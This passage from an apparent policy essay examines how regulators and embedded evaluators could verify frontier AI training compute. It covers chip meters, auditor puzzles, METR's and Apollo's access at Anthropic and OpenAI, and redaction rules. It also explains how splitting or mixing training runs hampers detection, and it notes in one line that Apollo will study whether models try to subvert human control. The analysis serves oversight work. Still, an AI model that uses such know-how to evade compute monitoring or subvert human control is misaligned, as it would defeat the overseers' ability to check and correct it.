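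Neither design is close to use. Onni Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. If work began now, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A meter also counts every operation on its chip, including inference and experiments, so someone would still have to work out which operations belonged to which model.

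Belfield describes a more modest idea in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets but leaves the run's total compute unknown.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators working inside the developers could avoid many of these technical problems, if their agreements allowed it. METR has probably come closest to this arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data that included training compute.

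Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of information the company considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly. If METR learned that a Claude model had passed 10^27 FLOP, Anthropic could therefore keep the number out of the report.

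METR said it was confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic had not come from faster growth in training compute. This is useful information that outsiders could not have obtained, but it is compatible with training runs of almost any size. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. When an evaluator works by invitation, the company can end an inquiry into its compute at any time.

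In mid-October, while METR was still working on this assessment, Anthropic gave it more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. This makes it more likely that METR could work out a model's total training compute, but the public is not much more likely to see the figure.

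OpenAI's programme is less suited to checking compute because its assessors study how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work on the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

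None of the four has the task of measuring or reporting training compute, but some could come across it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that offer assessors access to items such as source code, checkpoints, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs. Assessors could count the parameters in a checkpoint and might find the number of tokens in the documentation. METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, the kind of training that outsiders find hardest to estimate. But it will look at samples of the model's attempts, which don't show how many attempts there were.

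The publication rules would probably keep such a discovery from the public. Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that Astra had taken 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. Even then, OpenAI could ask for it to be redacted as confidential. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

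Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion even on its main subject.

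Both companies could easily fix this. An evaluator that already has the parameter count, the token count and the reinforcement learning records could certify whether a model was trained with more or less than 10^27 FLOP. That would give regulators and forecasters the fact they need without disclosing anything else.

### Divided and mixed runs

A training run is harder to verify if the developer splits it among sites or mixes it with inference. Published findings give only a rough idea of how much this matters at 10^27 FLOP. Ansari reports that workload classifiers become less accurate when training is spread across providers. Each provider would also see only its own share of the chip-hours, so a regulator would have to add up the figures from all of them.

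Splitting the run across sites would do less to hide the sites themselves. The 90-day run needs 270 MW, so developers would need at least 27 sites to keep each one within Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit, and Epoch AI says companies have demonstrated training across distant campuses only below frontier scale. Koopmanschap and Barten expect improvements in methods that need less communication between sites, which would make their limit less useful over time.

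The more immediate problem is that large sites normally run training alongside inference. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy less than a third of Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI shares with other companies, so it could begin and end with little change in what a satellite or an electricity meter records. SpaceXAI would know how many chips each tenant had used, but a regulator checking how many SpaceXAI had used for its own models would have to rely on the company's records.
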